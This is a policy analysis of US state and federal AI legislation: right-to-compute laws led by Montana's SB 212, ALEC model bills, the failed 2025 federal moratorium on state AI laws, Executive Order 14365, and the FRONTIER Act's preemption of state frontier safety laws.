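Several groups that oppose state AI safety bills also offer states model bills. Their best-known proposal is a "right to compute", under which government could restrict the use of computers and software only for a compelling reason. Montana enacted the first such law in April 2025. Similar bills have since stalled in New Hampshire and South Carolina, and Ohio's has cleared only a committee. A right created by ordinary statute cannot stop a later legislature from passing a frontier safety law. It mainly restrains state agencies and local governments.

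### From a draft to a state bill

Typically, a think tank or advocacy group drafts a bill and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) votes on whether to adopt it as a model. ALEC has more than 2,000 state legislators as members, and any of them can fill in their state's name and introduce the bill in their own legislature. Allied groups then promote it and testify for it.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group for lower taxes, reports in *Taxing Bias* (2025) that it wrote a model bill on AI taxes and that legislators and private-sector members of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) voted to adopt it in July 2025. The bill would stop states from taxing AI more heavily than similar software. Americans for Prosperity, the Koch network's main political group, recommends the bill to state policymakers in its *AI Policy Reform Playbook* and notes that no state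 has passed it.

Companies and trade associations vote on ALEC model bills that legislators later introduce under their own names. NetChoice takes part through its president's seat on ALEC's Private Enterprise Board. Legislators still choose which model bills to introduce, and most of their colleagues have to agree before one becomes law.

The State Policy Network, which connects free-market think tanks across the country, published a guide to the right to compute by Barkley and Chinault, two staff members of the Abundance Institute. They write that local think tanks supported the legislation in three states: the Frontier Institute was behind the bill in Montana, the Buckeye Institute testified for it in Ohio, and the Palmetto Promise Institute advocated it in South Carolina.

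### Where the right to compute came from

The right to compute became law before ALEC made it a model policy. Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* traced the idea to Steve Cobb, a former New Hampshire resident who worked for an AI startup and had written a model policy. Cobb was particularly worried by California's SB 1047. Keith Ammon, a Republican state representative in New Hampshire, took up the idea and proposed CACR 6, an amendment to the state constitution. Ammon said President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was a large part of the reason.

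CACR 6, a proposed amendment to the New Hampshire constitution, said that people's right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed" and would have barred laws that "unreasonably burden this right". It needed approval from the legislature and then from a supermajority of voters in November 2026, but the state House killed it.

In Montana, the bill came from the Frontier Institute. Tanner Avery, who worked on it there, told Pluribus News that it was partly a response to more than 600 AI bills states had considered in 2024. State senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican who had already gotten a law passed to protect cryptocurrency mining, introduced it as SB 212 on January 24, 2025. The governor signed it on April 16, according to Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025).

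ALEC adopted its model *Right to Compute Act* four months later, on August 11, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (Barkley, 2025). ALEC copied the model from Montana's law. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* calls the two nearly identical, and ALEC's text refers in places to "sections 1 through 7", which fits Montana's act but not the model's own nine sections.

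The Ohio and South Carolina bills also seem to draw directly on Montana's law. Both include a duty on critical infrastructure that ALEC left out of its model. All three texts also cite an international AI standard as "4200" instead of 42001, a mistake that three drafters are unlikely to have made independently. Ohio's sponsors introduced their bill in July 2025, before ALEC published its model, so ALEC's contribution there was promotion rather than drafting.

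| Measure | Whom it would restrain | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire CACR 6 (2025) | All state and local government, including later legislatures | Killed in the House |
| Montana SB 212 (2025) | State and local government, though later legislatures could override it | In force since April 2025 |
| Ohio HB 392 (2025) | State agencies and local government, but not the legislature | Approved by a House committee on June 10, 2026, with no floor vote listed since |
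| South Carolina H. 4657 (2026) | Same as Montana | Sent to a House committee in January 2026, with no vote listed |
| New Hampshire HB 1124 (2026) | Same as Montana | Passed the House in March 2026, then sent by the Senate to "interim study" in May |

New Hampshire's second attempt came closest to following Montana in enacting a right-to-compute law. A House committee voted 15 to 0 for HB 1124 (New Hampshire General Court, *relative to the right to compute*, 2026). But a Senate committee voted 5 to 0 to send the bill to interim study, and the full Senate agreed, which usually ends a bill in the last year of a legislative term.

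LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026) lists no progress after the bill's introduction, and unfinished bills in South Carolina lapse when the two-year session ends. Ohio's bill will also lapse unless both chambers pass it before the end of 2026. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* lists the committee's approval in June as the last action.

### Who wrote, who testified and who endorsed

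These groups played different roles, though news stories and critics often treat them as joint authors. The Frontier Institute has the best claim to have written Montana's law. Boeh (2025), in *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?*, an article for the Palmetto Promise Institute, wrote that the Frontier Institute "had a hand in the drafting". NetChoice gave the Frontier Institute a grant in 2024, but nothing connects that grant to the bill.

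Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute enthusiastically endorsed the Montana bill on X, but he said in R Street's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* that he had not been involved in writing the bill. R Street later sent a witness to Ohio.

| Group | Part in the right to compute |
|---|---|
| Frontier Institute | Helped draft Montana's law |
| ALEC | Turned Montana's text into a model, and its affiliate ALEC Action urged New Hampshire's Senate to pass HB 1124 |
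| Abundance Institute | Testified in Ohio and New Hampshire, and asked Ohio to change its wording |
| R Street | Endorsed Montana's bill and testified for Ohio's |
| NetChoice | Testified for New Hampshire's HB 1124 |
| Americans for Prosperity | Promoted Montana's law and testified for Ohio's bill through its Ohio chapter |
| Mackinac Center (a Michigan think tank) | Urged Michigan to pass a similar law |

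Of the groups that testified, the Abundance Institute came closest to drafting legislation. In its *Support for H.B. 392* (2025), Barkley asked Ohio legislators to adopt Montana's definition of a compelling interest, warning that a looser one could let regulators justify "wide-ranging restrictions". Barkley also offered to help write a section on how people could challenge violations.

The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* lists six outside groups that testified in favor of the bill, including the Buckeye Institute, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, and only one opponent, an environmental group called the Alliance for the Great Lakes. None of the groups that had campaigned for frontier safety laws in other states is listed, so legislators heard little about how the bill might affect AI safety.

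### What Montana's law says

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows government to restrict the lawful private use of computational resources only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". NetChoice (2026) called the same wording in New Hampshire's bill "strict scrutiny", the test that courts apply to laws restricting fundamental rights and that many laws fail.

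The law defines computational resources as any tools, technologies, systems or infrastructure that help people process, store, transmit or use information. That covers phones, encryption software, AI models and data centers. The definition includes analog tools, so it could also cover a paper notebook.

A compelling interest must be one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The law gives four examples:

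- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing or ending nuisances, in the traditional legal sense, that data centers cause

The list is not exhaustive. The bill as introduced recognized only interests in "public health or safety". The final law dropped that limit, which gives the government slightly more room to regulate.

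Another change weakened the law's safety provisions. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the system and return to human control within a reasonable time. Operators also had to test a backup plan and review it every year. An amendment that Zolnikov requested in committee removed these requirements.

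The enacted law requires the operator only to write a "reasonable" risk management policy that takes into account a recognized standard, such as the federal government's voluntary framework for AI risks. The operator can write the policy after starting to use the system. The law does not require the operator to publish the policy or show it to anyone, and it sets no penalty for failing to write one.

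Even this duty may apply to few systems, because it covers only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", and the law does not define that phrase. Colorado's 2024 act used the phrase for decisions such as hiring and lending. The operator of a program that controls valves at a water plant could argue that the program's decisions are not of that kind, even though they have serious consequences.

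Some supporters have described the law as stricter than it is. The Mackinac Center wrongly told readers in Michigan that Montana requires a shutdown mechanism and a yearly review, and Boeh made the same mistake. Both cited these requirements as evidence that a right to compute can be balanced with safety. A legislator who relied on either account might copy the Montana text believing it would keep humans in control of a power plant.

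### Testing a frontier safety law

If Montana's legislature copied California's SB 53 in 2027, a large developer might sue under the Right to Compute Act, assuming the act applies to later statutes.

The developer would first have to show that the new law restricts the use of computational resources. Montana could answer that a developer may train and release any model as long as it publishes and follows a safety framework. But the act counts any "condition" or "test" that restricts ordinary use as a government action, so the developer could argue that the framework is a condition on training. The act also refers to restrictions that infringe citizens' rights to property and free expression. The developer would probably repeat NetChoice's claim that forced publication violates free speech, and Montana might reply that a company is not a citizen.

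If the developer got past these points, the state would have to justify the law. Preventing mass deaths is not among the four listed interests, but it would almost certainly count as an interest of the highest order. The state would find it harder to prove that the law is necessary. The developer would call the danger speculative, and Montana could respond with companies' own findings that their models can give meaningful help in building biological weapons.

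A law like SB 53 would do fairly well on narrow tailoring because it imposes its fullest duties only on the largest developers and mainly requires disclosure. Illinois's audits would be easier to attack because a developer could point to California's disclosure rules as a less restrictive alternative. SB 1047, which barred some releases outright, would have been the most vulnerable. Barkley and Chinault use it as an example of an infringement. They concede its thresholds were meant to reach only the largest developers, but argue that it would have set a "permission slip" precedent for regulating smaller ones.

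The test would therefore probably allow the kind of frontier law that states have actually passed and endanger the kind that California's governor vetoed.

### What a statute can and cannot do to later laws

The developer would probably lose before a court reached these questions. One legislature generally cannot limit the next one's power to pass ordinary laws, a principle the US Supreme Court stated in *Fletcher v. Peck* in 1810. If two statutes conflict, courts usually apply the newer or more specific one. Montana's legislators could remove any doubt by writing that their frontier AI law applies "notwithstanding" the Right to Compute Act, or by repealing the act.

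A constitutional amendment like CACR 6 would have bound later legislatures, because a legislature cannot override the constitution with an ordinary bill. Montana's act tries to get some of the same effect by declaring that the state constitution's rights to property and expression already "embody" a right to use computing tools. If Montana's courts agreed, that right would bind later legislatures too. But judges decide what the constitution means, and they need not accept the legislature's view.

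A right to compute can still limit cities, counties and state agencies, which get their powers from the legislature and normally have to obey its statutes. New York's new AI office, for example, can consider adding reporting requirements by regulation. If New York had a law like Montana's, a developer could use it to challenge those requirements, but not to defeat the RAISE Act itself.

The committee-approved version of the *Ohio Right to Compute Act* restrains local governments and state agencies but excludes the General Assembly from its definition of a state agency. Ohio could therefore pass both this bill and a copy of SB 53 without conflict.

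The law may influence legislators more than judges. Barkley and Chinault argue that an explicit right gives future lawmakers a "clear baseline". Sponsors of a safety bill in Montana will have to explain why it is consistent with a right the state already recognizes, and some colleagues may vote no for that reason.

### Large companies and data centers

Critics say the laws would mainly help large companies, though supporters present them as protecting individuals. Gizmodo reported warnings that the laws would limit state and local governments' power to regulate AI projects while the largest technology companies were racing to build data centers.

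Local resistance to data centers has grown since Montana passed its law. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026), an analysis for an environmental justice group, found that about 11% of new state data center bills in 2026 offered or increased incentives for development, down from about 32% in an earlier set of bills. A right to compute could give developers a way to challenge local restrictions. Ohio's bill, for example, covers "permit requirements" as well as laws, and its definition of computational resources includes infrastructure.

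Both Montana's law and Ohio's bill make an exception for nuisances, which would normally include severe noise or pollution. Higher electricity bills or heavy water use might not qualify. Some free-market groups think even this exception is too wide. In *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025), Reason Foundation warned that hostile local governments could use nuisance rules to raise energy rates and extract revenue from data centers once they were built.

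Supporters reply that the right protects everyone. Ammon said the aim was to avoid a "dystopian future" in which three giant companies control the whole industry. Barkley and Chinault give the example of a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server.

The family would have a claim under Montana's law, but none of the frontier safety laws would create that problem, because their computing threshold is far beyond any home server. Colorado's 2024 act is a better example for Barkley and Chinault, because it did put duties on small businesses that used AI for important decisions. For now, though, large companies have the most to gain from limits on frontier rules and on data center restrictions.

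Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected more broadly, telling Pluribus News that the idea was "deeply out of touch" because polls show strong public support for AI rules. Supporters could answer that rights exist partly to protect people from majorities, though that argument suits a constitutional amendment better than a statute, which a majority of legislators can repeal.

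### Whether model bills add to the patchwork

Some groups that promote the right to compute also complain that state AI laws differ too much. *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026), ALEC's guide for legislators, refers to a "growing 50-state patchwork" and offers states seven model AI policies to pass. NetChoice testified in favor of New Hampshire's right to compute but opposed safety bills in other states, arguing in part that AI needs national rules.

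The inconsistency is smaller than it looks because a right-to-compute law puts almost no duties on companies, so a developer that follows California's law everywhere can operate in Montana without changing anything. A model bill can also make state laws more alike if legislators copy it closely.

Montana's right-to-compute law lets an infrastructure operator write its risk policy after deployment and requires the operator only to "consider" a recognized standard. Ohio's bill would require a policy that conforms to one, either before deployment or within a reasonable time afterwards. An operator working in both states would have to follow Ohio's stricter rule, much as a frontier developer follows the strictest of the three state safety laws. The groups behind these bills cannot consistently treat such differences as harmless here and as a reason for federal preemption elsewhere.

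Americans for Prosperity also recommends a much blunter measure, Idaho's Senate Bill 1067, which by the group's description would have barred the state and its localities from interfering by law with how anyone builds, trains or uses AI. Gizmodo reported that a measure similar to Montana's failed in committee in Idaho.

### Sandboxes and other models

ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act relies on a regulatory sandbox, in which a state temporarily relaxes some rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. The act would create an AI policy office to study existing rules, advise the legislature and sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements with companies. Senator Ted Cruz's proposed SANDBOX Act would apply a similar idea to federal rules.

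Utah is ALEC's main example of a sandbox. Its legislature unanimously created an AI office and "learning laboratory" in 2024. The office first studied AI and mental health, and its recommendations led to a 2025 law on the subject. Morabito praises that law for strengthening consumer protection, so a sandbox does not necessarily reduce regulation. It can also produce the evidence that skeptics say legislators lack.

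Americans for Prosperity lists nine other states with sandboxes, including Arizona, Kentucky and North Carolina, but does not say how many of these programs cover AI. Sandboxes have limited relevance to frontier safety because they can suspend only rules that the state already has. Companies that train frontier models also sell them nationwide, so a small supervised trial in one state would reveal little about catastrophic risk.

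Some of ALEC's other models add restrictions. Two extend existing criminal laws to AI-generated child sexual abuse material and to intimate deepfakes made without consent. Morabito notes that at least 46 states have passed laws on one or both subjects since ALEC approved the models in 2023. This is weak evidence of ALEC's influence, because the problem was widely known and Virginia had passed a law on intimate deepfakes in 2019. Another model declares that discrimination is still illegal when done with AI. ALEC offers it as an alternative to laws like Colorado's, which required companies to assess their systems for bias in advance.

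### How often model text becomes law

*Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, is the best-known count of copied bills. The reporters compared the text of bills with known model bills and found at least 10,000 over eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely. More than 2,100 of these, about one in five, became law. The count predates the current wave of AI bills and includes model bills from many kinds of groups.

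Right-to-compute measures have had a similar success rate so far, with one of the five in Montana, New Hampshire, Ohio and South Carolina becoming law, but five is too few for a firm comparison. Matching text also cannot show who influenced whom. Montana's law closely matches ALEC's model, but only the dates show that ALEC copied Montana.

Supporters of AI safety laws also copy legislative text, and New York and Illinois reused much of California's SB 53. So far, three states have full frontier AI laws, while only Montana has a right-to-compute law.

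## The campaign for Congress to override state laws

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a federal pause on new AI rules in May 2024. A year later, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with support from NetChoice, TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) and the Abundance Institute. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The main House proposals since then would override less state law and put more duties on developers. In November 2026, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill closest to the single national rule the groups want, announced a version that would let stricter state laws stand.

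### From a think tank's website to a House bill

Under Thierer's proposed "learning period moratorium", Congress would stop federal, state and local governments from creating certain new AI rules for a limited time. He repeated the proposal in April 2025 in a filing to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) argued that a pause would give smaller AI firms and open-source developers "breathing space" and give policymakers time to learn which problems needed regulation.

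He would have preferred that Congress comprehensively preempt state barriers to AI rather than pass a moratorium, but he doubted that members could agree on a federal framework. With a moratorium, Congress could stop the states without deciding what should replace their rules.

Thierer wrote that a moratorium should at least restrict state efforts to regulate the power or capabilities of frontier models, citing SB 1047 and similar safety bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. He also wanted it to limit algorithmic discrimination laws like Colorado's. This filing shows that safety bills were a specific target from early on, although supporters of preemption usually stress the total number of state AI bills.

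The committee approved a budget bill containing a moratorium on May 14, about six weeks after the filing. Later that month, Thierer testified for the moratorium before one of the committee's subcommittees. He warned of a "Sacramento Effect", in which state mandates hold American developers back much as European rules do. He also cited Democratic governors who had voiced doubts about state AI rules. Jared Polis of Colorado had endorsed a federal moratorium, while Ned Lamont of Connecticut had only expressed concern about "a patchwork quilt of regulations". A year later Lamont signed a broad AI law, SB 5, although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

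R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, an excerpt from a news story, credits Thierer with proposing the moratorium. The timing supports this but does not show who wrote the clause, which differed from his original idea. The clause restrained only state and local governments, not federal agencies, and it covered existing laws as well as new ones.

The change weakened one of Thierer's precedents, a 2004 law that kept regulators from burdening the young commercial spaceflight industry. Because the law restrained federal agencies, it was a good precedent for his 2024 proposal but a poor one for a moratorium on the states alone. In April he said correctly that it applied to "federal regulators", but in his May testimony he referred only to "regulators".

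### What the ten-year moratorium would have done

The moratorium in H.R. 1, the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act", would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" (Frazier and Thierer, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, 2025). The last term covered any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues "a score, classification, or recommendation" to influence or replace a human decision. The moratorium could therefore have applied to tools that most people would not call AI, such as a lender's scoring formula based on ordinary statistics.

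Under the bill's exceptions, states could have kept laws that mainly removed legal obstacles to AI or sped up permits, as well as general laws that treated AI like comparable non-AI systems. They could also have charged reasonable fees that treated AI the same way. Montana's right-to-compute law and an ordinary fraud statute would probably have survived.

The moratorium would have blocked frontier safety laws, because they put duties on AI developers that makers of comparable products don't have. Frazier and Thierer cited New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill as examples of the laws they wanted to prevent. They advised states to write technology-neutral laws instead, and suggested stronger anti-discrimination rules for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". The moratorium might have blocked even those rules, because it covered automated decision systems whether or not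 they used AI.

Supporters put the moratorium in a budget bill because such bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most legislation needs. However, the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions that have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. Supporters replied that a uniform national AI market would raise tax revenue, and they could cite a figure from CCIA's first fiscal estimate, which came out that same month.

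The House passed the bill on May 22, 2025, and on July 1 the Senate voted to remove the moratorium. The 99 senators who voted to remove it included Ted Cruz of Texas, its main advocate in the Senate, so fewer than 99 had opposed the idea from the start.

### Who supported the moratorium

Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which published a list of the moratorium's supporters. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* has 41 entries, which fall into these groups:

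| Type of supporter | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Business associations outside the technology industry | 12 | US Chamber of Commerce, National Retail Federation, Meat Institute |
| Companies | 8 | Google, Meta, the fiber network company Zayo |
| Technology trade associations | 7 | NetChoice, TechNet, CTA, SIIA |
| Advocacy and campaign groups | 7 | Americans for Prosperity, American Innovators Network |
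| Think tanks | 3 | Abundance Institute, American Enterprise Institute, Cato Institute |
| Investors | 2 | Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst |
| Trump administration officials | 2 | Howard Lutnick, David Sacks |

The largest group is industries that use AI rather than develop it. Two of its members represent apartment owners and managers, who may use software to screen tenants. A law like Colorado's could put duties on these owners and managers, though a frontier safety law would not. The moratorium's breadth therefore probably helped it win allies with little reason to support a bill limited to frontier models.

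Google and Meta are the only companies on the list that train frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are absent.

The number of entries on the list is a poor measure of independent support. One entry represents nearly 200 state and local chambers of commerce, so the total looks too small. But many of the others have ties to one another. Meta, for example, belonged to or worked with at least seven of the other organizations in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz is listed alongside the American Innovators Network, which it backs.

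The list is not a complete record of support, since it omits R Street, whose scholar had proposed the idea and testified for it. It also omits CCIA and Chamber of Progress. Chamber of Progress may have seen little advantage in publicly backing part of a Republican budget bill, because its main audience is Democrats.

CTA has contributed to the campaign mostly by endorsing it. It was on the moratorium list, and Gary Shapiro, then its chief executive, called for one national rule to replace state and local ones. Its gift to R Street in 2024, the year Thierer first proposed the moratorium, was far too small to suggest that CTA had paid for the idea. CTA may want a broad national rule because it represents many makers of consumer devices, which would have no duties under the frontier laws but might have to follow state rules on AI features in their products.

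### The SANDBOX Act and the defense bill

In May 2025, Cruz said he would include a ten-year moratorium in his bill on AI sandboxes. The SANDBOX Act he introduced that September offered companies relief from federal rules but did not override state laws. His accompanying policy framework did call for limits on state laws.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* names 25 supporters of the framework and the bill. Twelve of them had also been on the moratorium list, including NetChoice, TechNet, the Abundance Institute and the US Chamber. Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University were new, while CTA and Google did not appear. The list does not separate supporters of the framework from supporters of the bill, so it does not show which new supporters wanted to limit state laws.

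The next serious attempt came late that year, when technology companies and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, tried to add preemption to the defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so a provision in it can become law without enough support to pass on its own. CCIA published its $600 billion estimate during this push.

The attempt to put preemption in the defense bill failed. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). He added that Republicans were still looking at other places to put it.

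### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 nine days later, on December 11. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving certain leftover money from BEAD, the federal program that pays for broadband networks. NetChoice praised the order the same day.

Two Abundance Institute staff members had asked for similar measures nine months earlier. In *Comment on Request for Information*, a filing for the administration's AI Action Plan, Chilson and Smith (2025) proposed an "Anti-Patchwork Executive Order". They wanted federal agencies to specify which state AI rules would make a state lose funding from federal programs such as BEAD. They wanted the attorney general to prepare a strategy for supporting private lawsuits against state AI laws under the dormant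 Commerce Clause. They also asked the administration to press Congress to preempt state AI laws.

The order adopted versions of the filing's funding and litigation ideas, but this does not prove that the White House took them from the filing. Sacks had supported the moratorium and had his own reasons to continue the campaign. The filing allowed the government to reuse its contents without credit, so a lack of acknowledgment does not show whether the White House used it. Chilson and Smith wrote that the views were their own and not necessarily the Institute's.

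The litigation campaign has not extended to frontier safety laws. In April 2026, the Justice Department sought to join a lawsuit that xAI had filed against Colorado's 2024 act. This resembled Chilson and Smith's suggestion to support private lawsuits, but the department relied on the First and Fourteenth Amendments instead of the Commerce Clause. Colorado replaced the act the next month. Because the act concerned algorithmic discrimination, a ruling might have had little bearing on the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

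An executive order cannot itself override a state law. The order's funding condition could still make a state hesitate, but Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following July.

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Broadband Breakfast reported that CCIA's president, Matthew Schruers, welcomed its urgency but warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge." This suggests CCIA's support for a national rule depends on how much the rule requires.

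### NetChoice and the Federal Trade Commission

Trump's order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive business practices, to explain when that law overrides state AI laws. The theory was that a state law requiring an AI model to change truthful answers would force the developer to deceive its customers, so federal law would override it.

The FTC published a draft policy statement on July 1, 2026. In comments filed on July 31, NetChoice (2026) supported the administration's goal but argued that the statement could not achieve it alone. The draft was guidance without the force of law, and the statute behind it has no express preemption clause. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

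A company that relied on the statement would therefore have no sound defense if a state sued it. The FTC could also investigate the company for doing what a state's law required. NetChoice asked the FTC to promise not to penalize companies for obeying state laws in good faith.

NetChoice also thought the draft could discourage safety measures, because a company might face scrutiny for training its model to refuse dangerous requests without disclosing that training. NetChoice argued that consumers expect such refusals, and that declining to help with a cyberattack does not deceive anyone. The objection was sensible, and supporters of frontier safety laws could share it.

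Even if courts accepted the FTC's theory, it would not help much against SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315, which require developers to publish plans and report incidents but do not regulate what models answer.

NetChoice also wanted the FTC to supplement the statement with a report to Congress. The report would identify conflicting state mandates, document what they cost developers, and recommend a federal standard with an express preemption clause. Such a report could be useful because CCIA's estimates do not measure the cost of conflicting rules. NetChoice did not say which duties, if any, the federal standard should put on frontier developers.

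### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the moratorium in 2025, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It took a different approach from the moratorium by combining a pause on state rules with federal duties.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described the pause as a three-year ban on state regulation of AI model development. In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Industry, civil society and labor groups criticized the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported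 that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Seven weeks later, on July 23, the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because it would have overridden too much state law, but supported the new bill, as Trahan's office announced in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. One of the Democrats, Scott Peters of California, had signed a 2024 letter to Governor Newsom opposing SB 1047.

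The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three levels of duties, and each level adds to the one above it in the table:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
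| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed outside organization to assess its safety measures continuously |

The bill is stricter than the state laws in several ways. A developer would have to report the theft of a model even if nobody was hurt, which Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act does not require. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violations. None of the three state laws allows this.

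The FRONTIER Act's continuous assessments would also go further than Illinois's audits. The licensed organization would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, though a federal official would set minimum standards for these assessments. NetChoice had wrongly treated Illinois's audits as requiring a similar judgment.

### What Section 9(b) would bar

In exchange for these duties, Section 9(b) of the July version barred states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" regarding outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers.

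The word "new" could mean any duty that federal law does not already impose, or only duties in state laws passed after the FRONTIER Act. Under the second reading, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would remain in force. The sponsors intended to override them, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named all three as the kind of law the clause was aimed at. But a court would start from the text, so the ambiguity could have led to years of litigation.

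Section 9(b) also protected any company that builds, trains or owns an AI model, whereas the federal duties applied only above 10^26 operations. A state could not have required a safety plan from a company with a smaller but dangerous model, and the federal government would not have. Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 was that smaller models might be just as dangerous, and this clause would have stopped states from applying disclosure rules to them.

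The clause covered disclosure, audits and reporting, but it did not clearly cover a ban on releasing a dangerous model. California might therefore have lost SB 53 but remained free to pass the central prohibition in SB 1047, the bill Thierer had named as the minimum target. A court might still have decided that such a ban conflicted with the federal system, especially the Commerce Secretary's power to suspend models.

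### From a ceiling to a floor

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill that would change Section 9(b) to floor preemption, leaving more protective state laws in force. In the announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she promised to release the full text, but she had not done so by November 29. Trahan made the announcement alone and called the bill hers, so it does not show whether Obernolte accepts the change.

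The table shows how far the idea has moved since Thierer's proposal.

| Proposal | State rules it would stop | For how long | Federal duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer's moratorium (May 2024) | Certain new AI rules, along with new federal ones | A limited period | None |
| H.R. 1 (May 2025) | Most existing and new laws that target AI | Ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Rules on developing AI models | Three years | Safety plans, incident reports and audits |
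| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Catastrophic risk rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date | The same, plus continuous assessments and emergency orders |
| FRONTIER Act update (November 2026) | Rules less protective than the federal ones | Not yet known | Full text not yet released |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act restricted the states on fewer subjects than the June draft, but it dropped the three-year limit. Its restrictions would have lasted until Congress changed them.

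The change to a floor matters more. For example, the July version would have stopped Illinois from requiring audits twice a year instead of once, while a floor would allow it. Courts might have to decide whether a state law is "more protective" when it is stricter in one respect and weaker in another, such as a law that sets a shorter reporting deadline but covers fewer kinds of incidents.

### What the groups want from Congress

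| Group | Part in the 2025 moratorium | On the SANDBOX Act list | What it has asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street | Proposed it and testified for it | No | Comprehensive preemption, or a moratorium if Congress cannot agree on a framework |
| Abundance Institute | On the Senate list | Yes | In Chilson and Smith's filing, preemption of restrictive state laws |
| NetChoice | On the Senate list | Yes | A federal standard with an express preemption clause |
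| CTA | On the Senate list | No | One national rule in place of state and local ones |
| CCIA | Not on the list, but published a fiscal estimate in favor of preemption | No | One national standard |

All five want some form of federal ceiling on state rules, but they have said little about which safety duties they would accept in return. Chilson and Smith came closest to a specific offer when they suggested that developers who followed a set of "light-touch practices" could become exempt from other state and federal requirements. Those practices would be optional, whereas the FRONTIER Act's duties are mandatory and more demanding.

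A federal law that set only a floor could be worse for these groups than no federal law. Frontier developers would have to follow the federal rules and any stricter state ones, so the patchwork the groups complain about would remain. The groups would also have helped establish federal audits, after several of them fought audits in Illinois.

Existing state laws allow some federal rules to replace their own, which could leave developers with fewer duplicate duties, but each state would decide whether to allow it. The Illinois Senate had made independent audits a condition for accepting a federal rule, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act included them.

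The federal duties also change who has a reason to support preemption. Apartment owners, retailers and meat companies could have gained from a moratorium on nearly all state AI laws. They would gain almost nothing from a bill limited to catastrophic risk, because it would leave state rules on tenant screening and hiring in place. A few frontier developers would gain the most from a ban on stricter state rules, but they would also have to meet the new federal duties.

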